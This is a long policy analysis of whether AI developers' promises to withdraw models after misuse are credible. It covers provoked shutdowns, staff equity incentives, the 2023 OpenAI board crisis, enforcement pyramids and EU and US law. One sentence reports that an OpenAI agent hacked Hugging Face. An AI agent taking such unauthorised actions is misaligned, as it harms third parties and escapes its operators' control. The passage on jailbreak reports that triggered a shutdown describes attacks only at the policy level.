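Some groups and individuals would welcome a model's withdrawal. A rival developer could win its customers, and a hostile state could deprive American companies of a tool for defending their networks. A campaigner might believe the model should never have existed. If the developer has promised to shut the model down after serious misuse, each of them knows that misusing it is a way to get it withdrawn.

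Suppose a rival would gain 20 from the withdrawal and could use a false identity to stage a misuse event for 2. The rival profits on average whenever the chance of withdrawal is above 10%, and its net gain is 18 if withdrawal is certain. Making the promise more credible ought to strengthen deterrence, but it also makes this attack more attractive.

Nuclear strategists worried about a similar problem, a "catalytic" war, in which a third country tricks the two superpowers into fighting each other. Some of Eisenhower's officials suspected Chiang Kai-shek of trying to draw the United States into a war over Quemoy. But Chiang's base, Taiwan, was within range of the fighting, while someone who provokes the withdrawal of an AI model may lose nothing except a disposable account.

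There is no evidence that anyone set out to provoke the June shutdown. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Jassy told the Treasury secretary that he was also worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls to follow. Still, a report of a weakness, without any crime, was enough to take a rival's best model off the market for almost three weeks. Albergotti observed that AI safety experts had long called for a pause and that the White House might now have supplied one. People who want a pause might publish a jailbreak to get one, even though most of them would never commit a crime for that purpose.

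The incentive can also discourage honest reports, because a security firm that relies on a model may keep quiet about a flaw if reporting it could mean losing access to the model.

A developer can reduce the danger by investigating before it acts, but this leaves it discretion, which makes its threats less believable. It can also promise to act only on serious flaws. The scale that Anthropic proposed measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's technique would have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. Under such a rule, a rival could force a shutdown only by finding a flaw that the developer would badly want to know about. Anthropic's 2025 withdrawal promise was also somewhat resistant to provocation,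 because misuse alone did not trigger it.

### Whether customers would police one another

Shared punishment sometimes works by making a group control its own members. Daryl Levinson, an American legal scholar, argued in "Collective Sanctions" (2003) that punishing a group can make sense even when most of its members are blameless, because they may be better placed than the authorities to identify, watch and restrain offenders, and the threat gives them a reason to do it. Medieval English law put men into groups of about ten and fined the group if it failed to produce a member accused of a crime. Some lenders to the poor have used the same method, refusing new loans to a small group of borrowers until every member has repaid.

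This requires that members can see what the others are doing and can punish or expel an offender without losing much themselves. The offender must have something to lose by being expelled, and each member's effort must noticeably reduce the risk. Suppose ten neighbors would each lose 10 if any of them committed an offense. If one of them spends 1 on keeping watch and this lowers the chance of punishment by 20 percentage points, he saves 2 on average, for a net gain of 1. A customer of a model with a million users might lower the chance of withdrawal by one in a million, which saves him 0.00001 if he also stands to lose 10. He also doesn't know who the other customers are.

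The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn modeled shared punishment in a series of articles beginning in 1988 and found that it can fail even in small groups. A member may press others to obey while breaking the rule himself. If punishment seems harsh or obedience is burdensome, the group may unite against the authority and protect the offender. Something like this happened in June, when Anthropic's customers and the security experts directed their complaints mainly at the government, and Legion LegalTech sued it.

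The conditions are easier to meet when a developer threatens a single organization. A company that resells access to a model knows its own users, can remove them, and would lose its business if the developer cut it off. An employer can similarly monitor its staff. The developer would also lose far less by cutting off one such customer than by withdrawing the model, so the threat is easier to believe.

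Developers are a small group and can test one another's models, as Amazon did with Fable. After June, each had reason to fear a similar order if another company's careless release alarmed the government, which may help explain why several were willing to work on a common standard. The order could deter a developer in a way that it could not deter a misuser, because a developer can't escape the loss by opening another account. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow its procedure for sharing models before release. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would not defy the White House again.

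### Stopping harm that is still going on

A developer may have good reason to withdraw a model even if this deters nobody. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a model every day, withdrawing the model stops them from using it, whether or not anyone believed a threat to withdraw it beforehand. Prison similarly keeps a burglar off the streets even if the sentence deters no other burglar.

The value of withdrawing a model depends on how much harm would otherwise continue, how long a repair will take, and how many misusers can switch to another model. Suppose a flaw causes 5 units of harm a day, the repair takes ten days, and withdrawal causes a loss of 3 units a day. If the misusers have no other model, withdrawal prevents 50 units of harm for a loss of 30. If nine-tenths of them switch and do as much harm elsewhere, it prevents only 5 units for the same loss.

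The two sides in June disagreed mainly about these quantities. Officials believed that Fable could give attackers abilities that no other public model could, while government systems were unprepared. If they were right, even a few weeks' delay was valuable. Anthropic believed that attackers could already get the same help elsewhere and said it knew of no jailbreak that had led to a harmful result. Its tests support its view of Amazon's technique, but they can't rule out that someone would have found a more serious technique in those weeks.

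Withdrawal also takes the model away from defenders. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, objected that the order kept foreign governments from using the model just when allies were supposed to use it for cyber defense, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). If both defenders and attackers use a model to find flaws, withdrawing it leaves some flaws unfixed, which offsets some of the harm it prevents.

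A narrower step might have served the government's purpose with much less disruption. Fable already had classifiers that blocked dangerous requests, and Anthropic could have made them block nearly all security work while it studied the report, leaving everyone else with a working model. That would have addressed the fear about the jailbreak, but not the fear that a foreign intelligence service might copy the model by collecting its answers, since the service could have learned a good deal from answers on other subjects.

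## Staff who would pay for a shutdown

The government issued the June order, and Anthropic's staff had no say in it. When a developer chooses to withdraw a model, its managers have to give the order and its engineers have to carry it out. The game treated the developer as a single player that weighed a benefit of 30 against a loss of 100. In a real company, the people making the decision bear much of the loss, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who escape harm.

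Most staff at AI developers own shares in their company, which may lose value if it shuts down a model. The teams that sell and support the model may have nothing left to do, and bonuses that depend on revenue shrink. Researchers use their company's models to write code and run experiments, so a shutdown that extends to internal use slows their work, as it did for Anthropic's foreign-national staff in June. Whoever first proposes the shutdown also risks losing the trust of colleagues who spent a year building the model and think the alarm is false.

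### What staff own

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Its employees held options, which let them buy shares at a fixed price, and restricted stock units, which turn into shares if the employee stays long enough. At the offer price, these covered shares worth $232.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion*, 2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees, so the average was $43.9 million before tax. The company was worth $1.6 trillion after its first week of trading (Dina, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*, 2026).

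OpenAI's shares do not trade publicly, so its staff depend on the company to arrange occasional sales. In August 2026 it bought back about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Staff had sold another $6.6 billion in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026. The listing may slip to 2027, according to Сарычева's *OpenAI выкупила акции сотрудников на $7 млрд*.

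A shutdown is hardest to order just before such a sale, when even a brief fall in the price would hurt people who are about to sell. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted to buy, and 金融界 suggests that some were waiting for a better price after the listing. Anthropic also considered unusually long lockups, periods after a listing when existing shareholders may not sell, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. During a lockup, the company's decisions can lower the value of shares that staff can't yet sell. Once staff have sold, they have less to lose from a shutdown and can better afford to resign.

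### An illustrative calculation

The table shows what an average Anthropic employee would lose if a withdrawal reduced the company's value. The falls in value are hypothetical. The other figures are based on the offer price and the number of employees at the end of September 2026.

| Assumed fall in company value | Average loss per employee | Loss to all staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0.9 million | $4.6 billion |
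| 10% | $4.4 million | $23.2 billion |
| 30% | $13.2 million | $69.7 billion |

Hardly any employees own close to the average, because early employees usually own far more than recent ones. Someone with $44 million may also care less about losing a tenth of it than someone with $400,000 who is about to buy a house. And the shares might not fall, since Anthropic's rose in November when it announced a pause in new releases.

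Adding the $23.2 billion to the developer's cost in the game would count the same loss twice. A share price falls because investors expect lower profits, and the game's cost already includes lost sales. Staff instead change the calculation through what they might do to avoid their share of the loss, such as arguing, delaying, leaking or threatening to leave.

In a version of the game where withdrawing the model brings the developer a benefit of 30 and a loss of 20, the developer would normally withdraw it. If most of its researchers left in protest, it would lose another 50. The expected loss from withdrawal is then 20 plus 50 times the chance of a walkout. If that chance is above 20%, the developer does better by leaving the model in service.

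The staff's threat, like the developer's, is weak because it would be expensive to carry out. Anthropic's employees still had to earn their restricted stock units by staying, and these were worth about $85 billion at the offer price, or an average of $16 million per employee. An employee who quit over a loss of $4.4 million would give up far more than that, unless a rival made up the difference. But the threat can still work if the board thinks there is at least a one in five chance that employees would carry it out.

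### OpenAI's board and its staff, November 2023

Staff at a leading developer have made such a threat once. On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a company, and its directors answered to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity, so investors had no vote. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Dupré, 2026) recounts the directors' announcement that Altman "was not consistently candid" with them. They gave the public no examples. The board also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as its chairman, and he resigned the same day.

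Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return, but the board refused. On Sunday night it named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, to replace Mira Murati, whom it had made interim chief executive two days earlier. Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

In an open letter circulated on Monday, OpenAI's employees wrote that they might join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone, unless all the directors resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the text. By the end of the day, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), though the Associated Press could not confirm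 that every signature was genuine (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). One signer was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the dismissal as a director and now said publicly that he regretted it.

OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return under a new board. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept his seat.

Many of the signers had been about to make money. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that OpenAI had recently received a valuation of $86 billion, which would let employees sell some of their stock options for cash. Fortune (2023) wrote that without Altman and Brockman, the company's venture capital investors would probably lose confidence in the remaining team and their investment could go to zero. Such a collapse would also have ruined the employees' sale, which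 went ahead after Altman returned.

### Money, loyalty and distrust

The pending sale is the simplest explanation for the letter. It gave people with large holdings a strong reason to want the old management back within days, and Fortune reported hearing that one of the venture capital firms had helped draft the letter. Current and former employees later told Business Insider that hardly anyone wanted to work for Microsoft, and one former employee called the threat a bluff, according to Wccftech. Moving would have meant giving up OpenAI shares, so the signers' money was safest if they threatened to leave but never had to do it.

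But money doesn't explain why support was almost unanimous, since recent recruits had little or nothing to sell. The letter is mostly about the board's competence. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the letter's complaint that the directors had rejected every compromise and had replaced Murati within two days "against the best interests of the company". Even employees with no financial stake had reason to distrust a board that had dismissed a popular leader and wouldn't say why.

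Some people signed because they felt they had to. Others at the company told Business Insider that colleagues had applied pressure. By Monday evening only 23 employees had not signed, and anyone who expected Altman to win would not have wanted to be one of so few. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, said on a podcast in 2024 that staff had heard that either Altman would return immediately or the company would be destroyed. She also said that people were afraid to oppose him.

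Two of the signatures fit her account especially well. Sutskever signed although he had helped remove Altman. Murati signed too, although she testified in 2026 that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Both had reasons to distrust Altman but asked for his return, probably because they thought OpenAI would otherwise end.

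Money, loyalty and distrust of the board all pushed staff toward signing, so the letter can't show how much each motive mattered. An employee might have signed because they admired Altman, wanted to sell shares or feared for a colleague's visa. Money probably made the threat urgent, and the board's silence made it easy to join.

### What a board would face

Altman's dismissal was not a shutdown, and it was not clearly about safety. Lawyers OpenAI hired to review it concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust between him and the directors, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Staff might have behaved differently if the board had shown them evidence that a model was dangerous.

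Still, the episode is directly relevant to whether outsiders can believe a commitment that would be damaging to keep. According to the letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Under the nonprofit's charter, that could well have been true. OpenAI therefore had decision-makers who were willing to accept the damage from carrying out a threat, which a believable threat seems to require. The staff took this willingness as proof that the directors were unfit, and within days most of those directors were gone. Outsiders who rely on a board's resolve therefore also have to ask whether the directors would be removed for acting on it.

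The staff won with a threat that many of them probably didn't mean. The directors could not be sure they were bluffing, and losing nearly the whole company would have been so damaging that even a modest chance of it was frightening. Microsoft's offer made the threat more plausible because it gave every signer somewhere to go.

A board could switch a model off before staff had time to organize a revolt. Anthropic took two models offline in less than five hours in June 2026, while OpenAI's staff needed three days to produce their letter. Keeping the model off is harder, because new directors can switch it back on. A board would be more likely to succeed if it explained its reasons to staff at once and avoided acting shortly before a share sale. It would also help to have the chief executive's support, because staff loyal to the chief executive would then be more likely to back the board.

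Anthropic's rules give its founders and staff a more orderly way to resist. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects a majority of the board. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Employees have a special class of shares that carries votes on a few questions but no right to profits. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, directors chosen by the trust could order a withdrawal, but the founders and employees, whom it would hurt most, might be able to end the trust's power to elect those directors.

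Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares and has pledged to give away 80% of that stake. At the offer price, each stake is worth roughly $20 billion, of which the founder would keep $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $400 million and the causes they support $1.6 billion. The pledge weakens the selfish reason to avoid a shutdown, but a founder who expects to do a great deal of good with the money may be just as reluctant to lose it.

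### Customers who want a model back

Customers can also put pressure on a company. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, a popular older model, from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built routines around GPT-4o, and others had come to think of it as a friend. So many complained that Altman promised the next day to bring it back for paying customers, and it returned within days. He also promised plenty of notice if OpenAI ever removed it again.

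On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, and this time it kept to the date despite more protests. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that was probably several hundred thousand people, but too few to make OpenAI reverse its decision.

OpenAI withdrew the model in August to simplify its product line, not in response to misuse, so it could bring the model back easily and without endangering anybody in any obvious way. A company that had withdrawn a model for safety would have a better answer to angry customers. But it would also have to act at once, while most of them were still using the model, and OpenAI gave in under those conditions. Its lasting withdrawal came after it had given customers six months to move gradually to newer models.

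### Staff who hold a company to its word

Staff don't always put the share price first. In the spring of 2024 several safety researchers left OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had helped lead its work on controlling future AI systems, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leaving could be expensive, because OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign nondisclosure agreements or risk losing their shares, according to Business Insider's *Despite recent apologies and reassurances, documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured* (2024).

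Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April, refused to sign. He told The New York Times that he had put about $1.7 million in shares at risk. He kept the shares because OpenAI dropped the practice after the press revealed it, but he could not have counted on that when he refused. His choice is better evidence of what staff will sacrifice for safety than the 747 signatures are of what they will do for money, because in his case principle conflicted with financial interest.

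Resignations have continued. An Anthropic employee named Coxon left shortly before the company's listing. He had joined earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and he told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving, according to The State of AI. A resignation like this embarrasses a company that is considering dropping a promise, but it also removes someone who would have argued against dropping it. If enough such people leave, those who remain will find it easier to agree to drop it.

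A much larger group, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, spoke up without leaving their jobs by signing an open letter on July 28, 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei's September essay calling for slower progress had nearly the same title. The letter may have influenced him, or he may have just shared its signers' worries.

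The signers were asking for less than a shutdown. If governments slowed every developer together, no company would lose its place to a rival, and staff would keep most of what they owned. The 1,100 signers were also a minority. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been only about a fifth of its staff. But they signed a request that could reduce the value of their own shares, and a chief executive who wanted to slow down could point to them when investors objected.

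Internal reporting channels help in a less public way. Anthropic's scaling policy has let employees report breaches anonymously, and California's SB-53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for warnings about catastrophic risk and forbids them to punish staff who use it. A manager who wants to skip a promised test must then consider that any colleague who knows about it could report it. These channels work only against breaches, so staff had no breach to report when Anthropic openly rewrote its promise to pause in February 2026.

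### When punishing a company punishes its workers

Governments hesitate for similar reasons when a penalty would fall on employees who did nothing wrong. Their usual example is Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, which had about 28,000 employees in the United States. Its staff had destroyed documents about Enron, an energy company whose fraudulent accounts Andersen had approved, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. A convicted firm could not audit publicly traded companies, so Andersen gave up that work by the end of August. In 2005, after the firm had collapsed, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction.

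Many of Andersen's clients left before the jury reached its verdict, some when the Enron scandal broke and others when prosecutors charged the firm in March. Lawyers still often blame the conviction for the firm's collapse, and prosecutors learned from the case to be careful. They came to rely more on agreements under which a company pays, reforms and avoids a conviction. In 2005 they made such an agreement with KPMG, another large accounting firm, which paid $456 million over illegal tax shelters.

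John Coffee, an American law professor, described the underlying problem in 1981 and called it the "deterrence trap". No company can pay more than it owns, so even the largest possible fine may be too small to deter an offense that is hard to detect. In his example, a company with $10 million could gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of getting caught is below 10%, deterring it would take a fine of more than $10 million, which it could not pay. Coffee also warned that very large fines harm workers, customers and shareholders, which makes judges reluctant to impose them.

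AI developers are so rich that ordinary fines are far below this limit. The average Anthropic employee's shares are worth more than 40 times SB-53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation. But deterring a very large offense could still require a fine above the limit. If a developer worth $850 billion could gain $100 billion by secretly breaking a rule, and had a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $1 trillion.

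Coffee's remedy was to make a guilty company issue new shares and give them to a fund for victims. The existing owners would lose part of their stake, but the company would keep its cash and would not need to dismiss anyone. At an AI developer, the workers are also owners. If Anthropic had to issue enough new shares to reduce every existing owner's stake by 10%, the average employee would lose the same $4.4 million as in the earlier calculation. Unlike a shutdown, this would not harm jobs, customers or research tools, and it would give staff a reason to report a violation before the company was penalized.

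Prosecutors may also have generalized too far from Andersen, which was unusually fragile because an auditor sells little besides its reputation and its legal right to audit. Gabriel Markoff's *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* (2013) examined publicly traded companies that American courts convicted between 2001 and 2010 and found none that failed because of its conviction. But the companies most likely to collapse may be missing from his sample because prosecutors, fearing another Andersen, spared them.

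An AI developer is probably sturdier than that. The government took away Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, and by July private trades valued the company at $1.2 trillion, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). Officials considering another temporary order have little reason to fear that it would put thousands of people out of work.

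## Commitments that would be believed

A developer that can threaten only to shut down its model resembles a regulator whose only real penalty is to take away a company's license. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *The Benign Big Gun* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992), a chapter of their book *Responsive Regulation*, that such a regulator will seldom punish anyone. Their example was taking a television station off the air, which is so drastic that an agency can do it only after an extraordinary offense, so its ordinary warnings have little credibility. Similarly, in criminal law, juries that think death is too harsh a sentence for rape refuse to convict rapists, and many police officers won't arrest drunk drivers if the law requires prison.

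Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy was the enforcement pyramid, a graded response that starts with persuasion. If a company still doesn't comply, the regulator sends a warning letter, then fines the company, prosecutes it, suspends its license and finally revokes the license. Most cases should end near the bottom of the pyramid, because a company that resists can expect a slightly harsher step that the regulator has little reason to avoid. Ayres and Braithwaite made the comparison with nuclear strategy themselves, citing Schelling and observing that a country with nuclear weapons but no conventional forces may be more vulnerable than one with a range of smaller responses.

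The evidence for the pyramid is weaker than its fame suggests. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* drew on a classification of 96 Australian regulators, in which one group, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. He suggested that a severe penalty at the top helps regulators succeed through persuasion at the bottom, but the data could not show whether these agencies were more effective than others. His later *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory* (2014) examined the criticism that some of the theory's claims become false when the top penalty is violent. That criticism applies to Dulles's threat of bombing but not to a developer's threats, which are nonviolent.

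The pyramid also assumes that the regulator knows whom it is dealing with, and a developer may not. Unlike a mining company, a banned user can come back next week under another name and start again at the bottom. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really Responsive Regulation*, also complained that the pyramid and similar approaches offer little guidance on detecting offenses. A developer can therefore use a pyramid most effectively against business customers it can identify. Governments can use one against developers, which are few and easy to find.

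### Five responses to misuse

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues listed five kinds of response that can serve as the steps of a developer's pyramid. They intended the list as a set of tools that a company could combine, but it runs roughly from measures that affect one user to measures that affect everyone. Developers have since used all five in some form.

| Response | What it can include | Use since 2023 |
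|---|---|---|
| Restrictions on users | Bans, or access only for approved users | Anthropic bans accounts by the million and first gave Mythos 5 only to trusted organizations |
| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, users or applications | Anthropic's usage policy lets it slow or limit a suspected offender |
| Limits on abilities | Filters on answers, shorter memory, less freedom to act alone | Anthropic's classifiers block dangerous requests and pass some of them to an older model |
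| Limits on uses | A ban on high-stakes applications | Microsoft cut off services that an Israeli military unit had used for mass surveillance |
| Shutdown | Removal from the market, or destruction of the model | Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under a government order |

Companies had switched off AI systems before. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because it was posting abuse, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it, and they worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as other businesses came to depend on them.

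The middle steps matter most for credibility. Suppose thousands of people learn a trick that gets a model to write malicious software. Banning them one at a time is too slow, and withdrawing the model would gain the developer 30 but lose it 100, as in the earlier game. If the developer could switch off only the ability they are abusing, it would gain 20 and lose 8. That would leave it 12 better off, so people can believe that it will do so.

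This also makes a shutdown less believable. A shutdown used to leave the developer 70 worse off than its best alternative, doing nothing. Now it leaves the developer 82 worse off, because the best alternative brings a gain of 12. A developer with good milder responses should expect people to believe that it will use them and to doubt that it will ever go further. To make the most drastic step credible too, the developer has to change what it would gain or lose by taking that step.

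### Paying for a promise, or making it impossible to break

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) considered how the United States could assure rival governments that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They distinguish costly signals, which give or risk something of value, from foreclosure guarantees, which make the promise difficult or impossible to break. Although they write about assurances between states, part of their analysis also applies to a developer's pledge to withdraw a dangerous model, since that is an assurance too, made mainly to the public.

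Patell and Guest conclude that money already spent is a poor way to reassure anyone. A government that plans to attack gains at least as much from being trusted as a peaceful one does, so it would be willing to spend the money too. Similarly, a large safety budget doesn't prove that a developer would stop selling a dangerous model, because a company that intends never to stop also benefits from looking careful. A deposit that the company gets back only if it keeps its promise is more convincing. They call this a reducible cost.

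They also warn that the reward for breaking a promise can outgrow the penalty. A deposit of $100 million would once have been a large sum for an AI company, but in the summer of 2026 Anthropic took in that much about every 13 hours. A deposit should therefore rise with sales. A new chief executive may also care less about a predecessor's promise.

A foreclosure guarantee for a state would remove its ability to attack. A developer would have to give up the ability to leave a dangerous model running, for instance by letting an outside body hold a digital key that the model needs to run. Outsiders would find it hard to check that no copy was running without the key. But companies have an advantage over states because courts can enforce their contracts. Patell and Guest worry that a powerful enough United States could take its deposit back by force, which a developer could not do to a bank.

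*Agreements Have a Clock* also concerns states, and derives an exact condition for when a country would carry out its threat to end a pause if it caught another country cheating. The value of regaining its position, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race, must exceed the extra development cost plus the extra expected loss from a more dangerous race. In the paper's example, the two sides come to 1.2 and 0.8, so the threat is credible. This is the willingness condition applied to states, so it carries over easily to developers.

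The paper's result on detection applies less well to AI misuse. In the same example, a country gets 2.5 by keeping the agreement, 3.2 by cheating undetected and 1.0 if the other country catches it in time. Cheating is no longer worthwhile on average once the chance of detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32%. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A developer may be able to tolerate that for spam but not for a biological weapon, so it can't rely on deterrence for the worst kinds of misuse, even when misusers would do worse on average than those who comply.

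### Testing the devices

A specific trigger makes a broken promise easy to recognize, but that makes a developer more willing to act only if someone will penalize the company for breaking it. O'Brien and colleagues give a usable example. If there is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting, limits the model to users who need it for safety, and moves everyone else to an older one until it has fixed the problem. An outsider could check whether the company had taken these steps, which would be impossible if it had only promised to respond "as appropriate".

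People who own no shares in a company are more willing to order a suspension because they don't lose money by it. Drug trials put such people on independent safety boards. AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson each paused a Covid-19 vaccine trial after a participant fell ill. When that happens, the investigators tell the company, which tells the regulator and the safety board. Either the company or the board can stop the trial, and the board then investigates and recommends whether to restart it. Toyota went further and let any worker on its production line stop the line by pulling a cord. But a company's owners may replace an independent panel, as happened to OpenAI's directors in 2023. A panel that loses no money from a suspension may also order one too readily, which is a reason to let it suspend a model for days but not permanently.

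Automatic suspension takes effect without anyone having to decide on it. American stock exchanges, for example, halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. The case for automation is strongest where harm spreads before managers can respond. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that shuts down for all but essential users when customers mark more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory. The threat of a brief halt is easy to believe because the halt would do the developer so little harm that it might well have ordered one anyway. But the threat does little to deter misusers, who can wait or go elsewhere.

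Insurance makes withdrawal less expensive, so a developer can make its threat believable with a smaller deposit. Shipowners have long shared large losses through mutual clubs, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could do the same for a company that has to withdraw a model. Suppose the club pays half of the developer's loss of 100, and the developer forfeits a deposit of 25 if it fails to act. Withdrawal then leaves it 20 worse off (30 − 100 + 50), and doing nothing leaves it 25 worse off, so it withdraws the model. Without the insurance, the deposit would have to exceed 70. An insured company may take less care to avoid the problem, so the club would need to inspect its members and refuse to pay the careless ones.

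Public reports make the threat of a ban more credible, because other users would otherwise seldom see bans happen. This is especially so if the reports include how often the trigger for a ban occurred. But publishing reports does not by itself penalize anyone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in holding that accountability requires that outsiders can see what an organization does, and that a competent body can make it justify itself and can impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and considers companies' voluntary commitments the weakest by design.

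An outside enforcer, such as a court, an app store or the cloud company that hosts the model, can supply the missing consequences. It meets the willingness condition more easily than the developer because it doesn't lose the model's sales, though a cloud company would lose a large customer. Governments have the strongest powers, which have grown quickly.

### What the law can now require

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since August 2, 2026. According to the current text on its *Article 93* page, the Commission may "request" that a company meet its obligations, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses faces a fine. In the act, "withdraw" means preventing a system from reaching the market, and "recall" means taking it back or disabling it once customers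 have it. A recall is therefore closer to what Anthropic did in June, though it would apply only within the EU.

The European Commission's published guidance describes its powers much as Ayres and Braithwaite would have advised. The Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions. If these fail, it can demand information, test the model, require safeguards, impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or request a recall. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

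It has also mentioned the top of the pyramid in public. In July an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On September 11, when asked about incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could withdraw or even recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A month later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described such incidents as the law's first real test.

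The Commission would risk little by carrying out a recall, beyond angering European customers and perhaps the US government. Its weaker points are detection and the size of the fine. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The maximum fine, 3% of a year's worldwide turnover, equals about 11 days of sales. If a fifth of a developer's sales were in the EU, that fine would exceed the sales lost to a recall there only if the recall lasted less than about 55 days. A company facing a longer recall might prefer to pay the fine, unless it expected further fines.

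Article 93 also gives developers something like Schelling's enforceable bet. If a company offers to reduce a serious risk during talks with the Commission, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. A developer that wanted people to believe its pledge could ask for this. The provision covers only the most powerful models, and only risks that matter across the EU, so it would suit a promise about biological weapons better than one about fraud.

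The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and the EU's Code of Practice, which most of them have signed, sets deadlines. A company must send a first report within two days if its model may have caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the law.

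California's SB-53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines an incident narrowly, to include harm from a catastrophic risk and some thefts and losses of control, but not ordinary fraud or deepfakes. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives state officials a specific power to order a model's withdrawal. The federal government has forced a withdrawal by using export controls, which Congress did not write for that purpose.

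Amodei proposed a federal law in November 2026, in the essay that announced Anthropic's pause. It would require leading developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and admit evaluators into their offices. The government could block training it judged too dangerous. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals would give the hardest decisions to people who don't own shares in the developers. They would also apply to competitors, which would remove Anthropic's main reason for not promising to pause alone.

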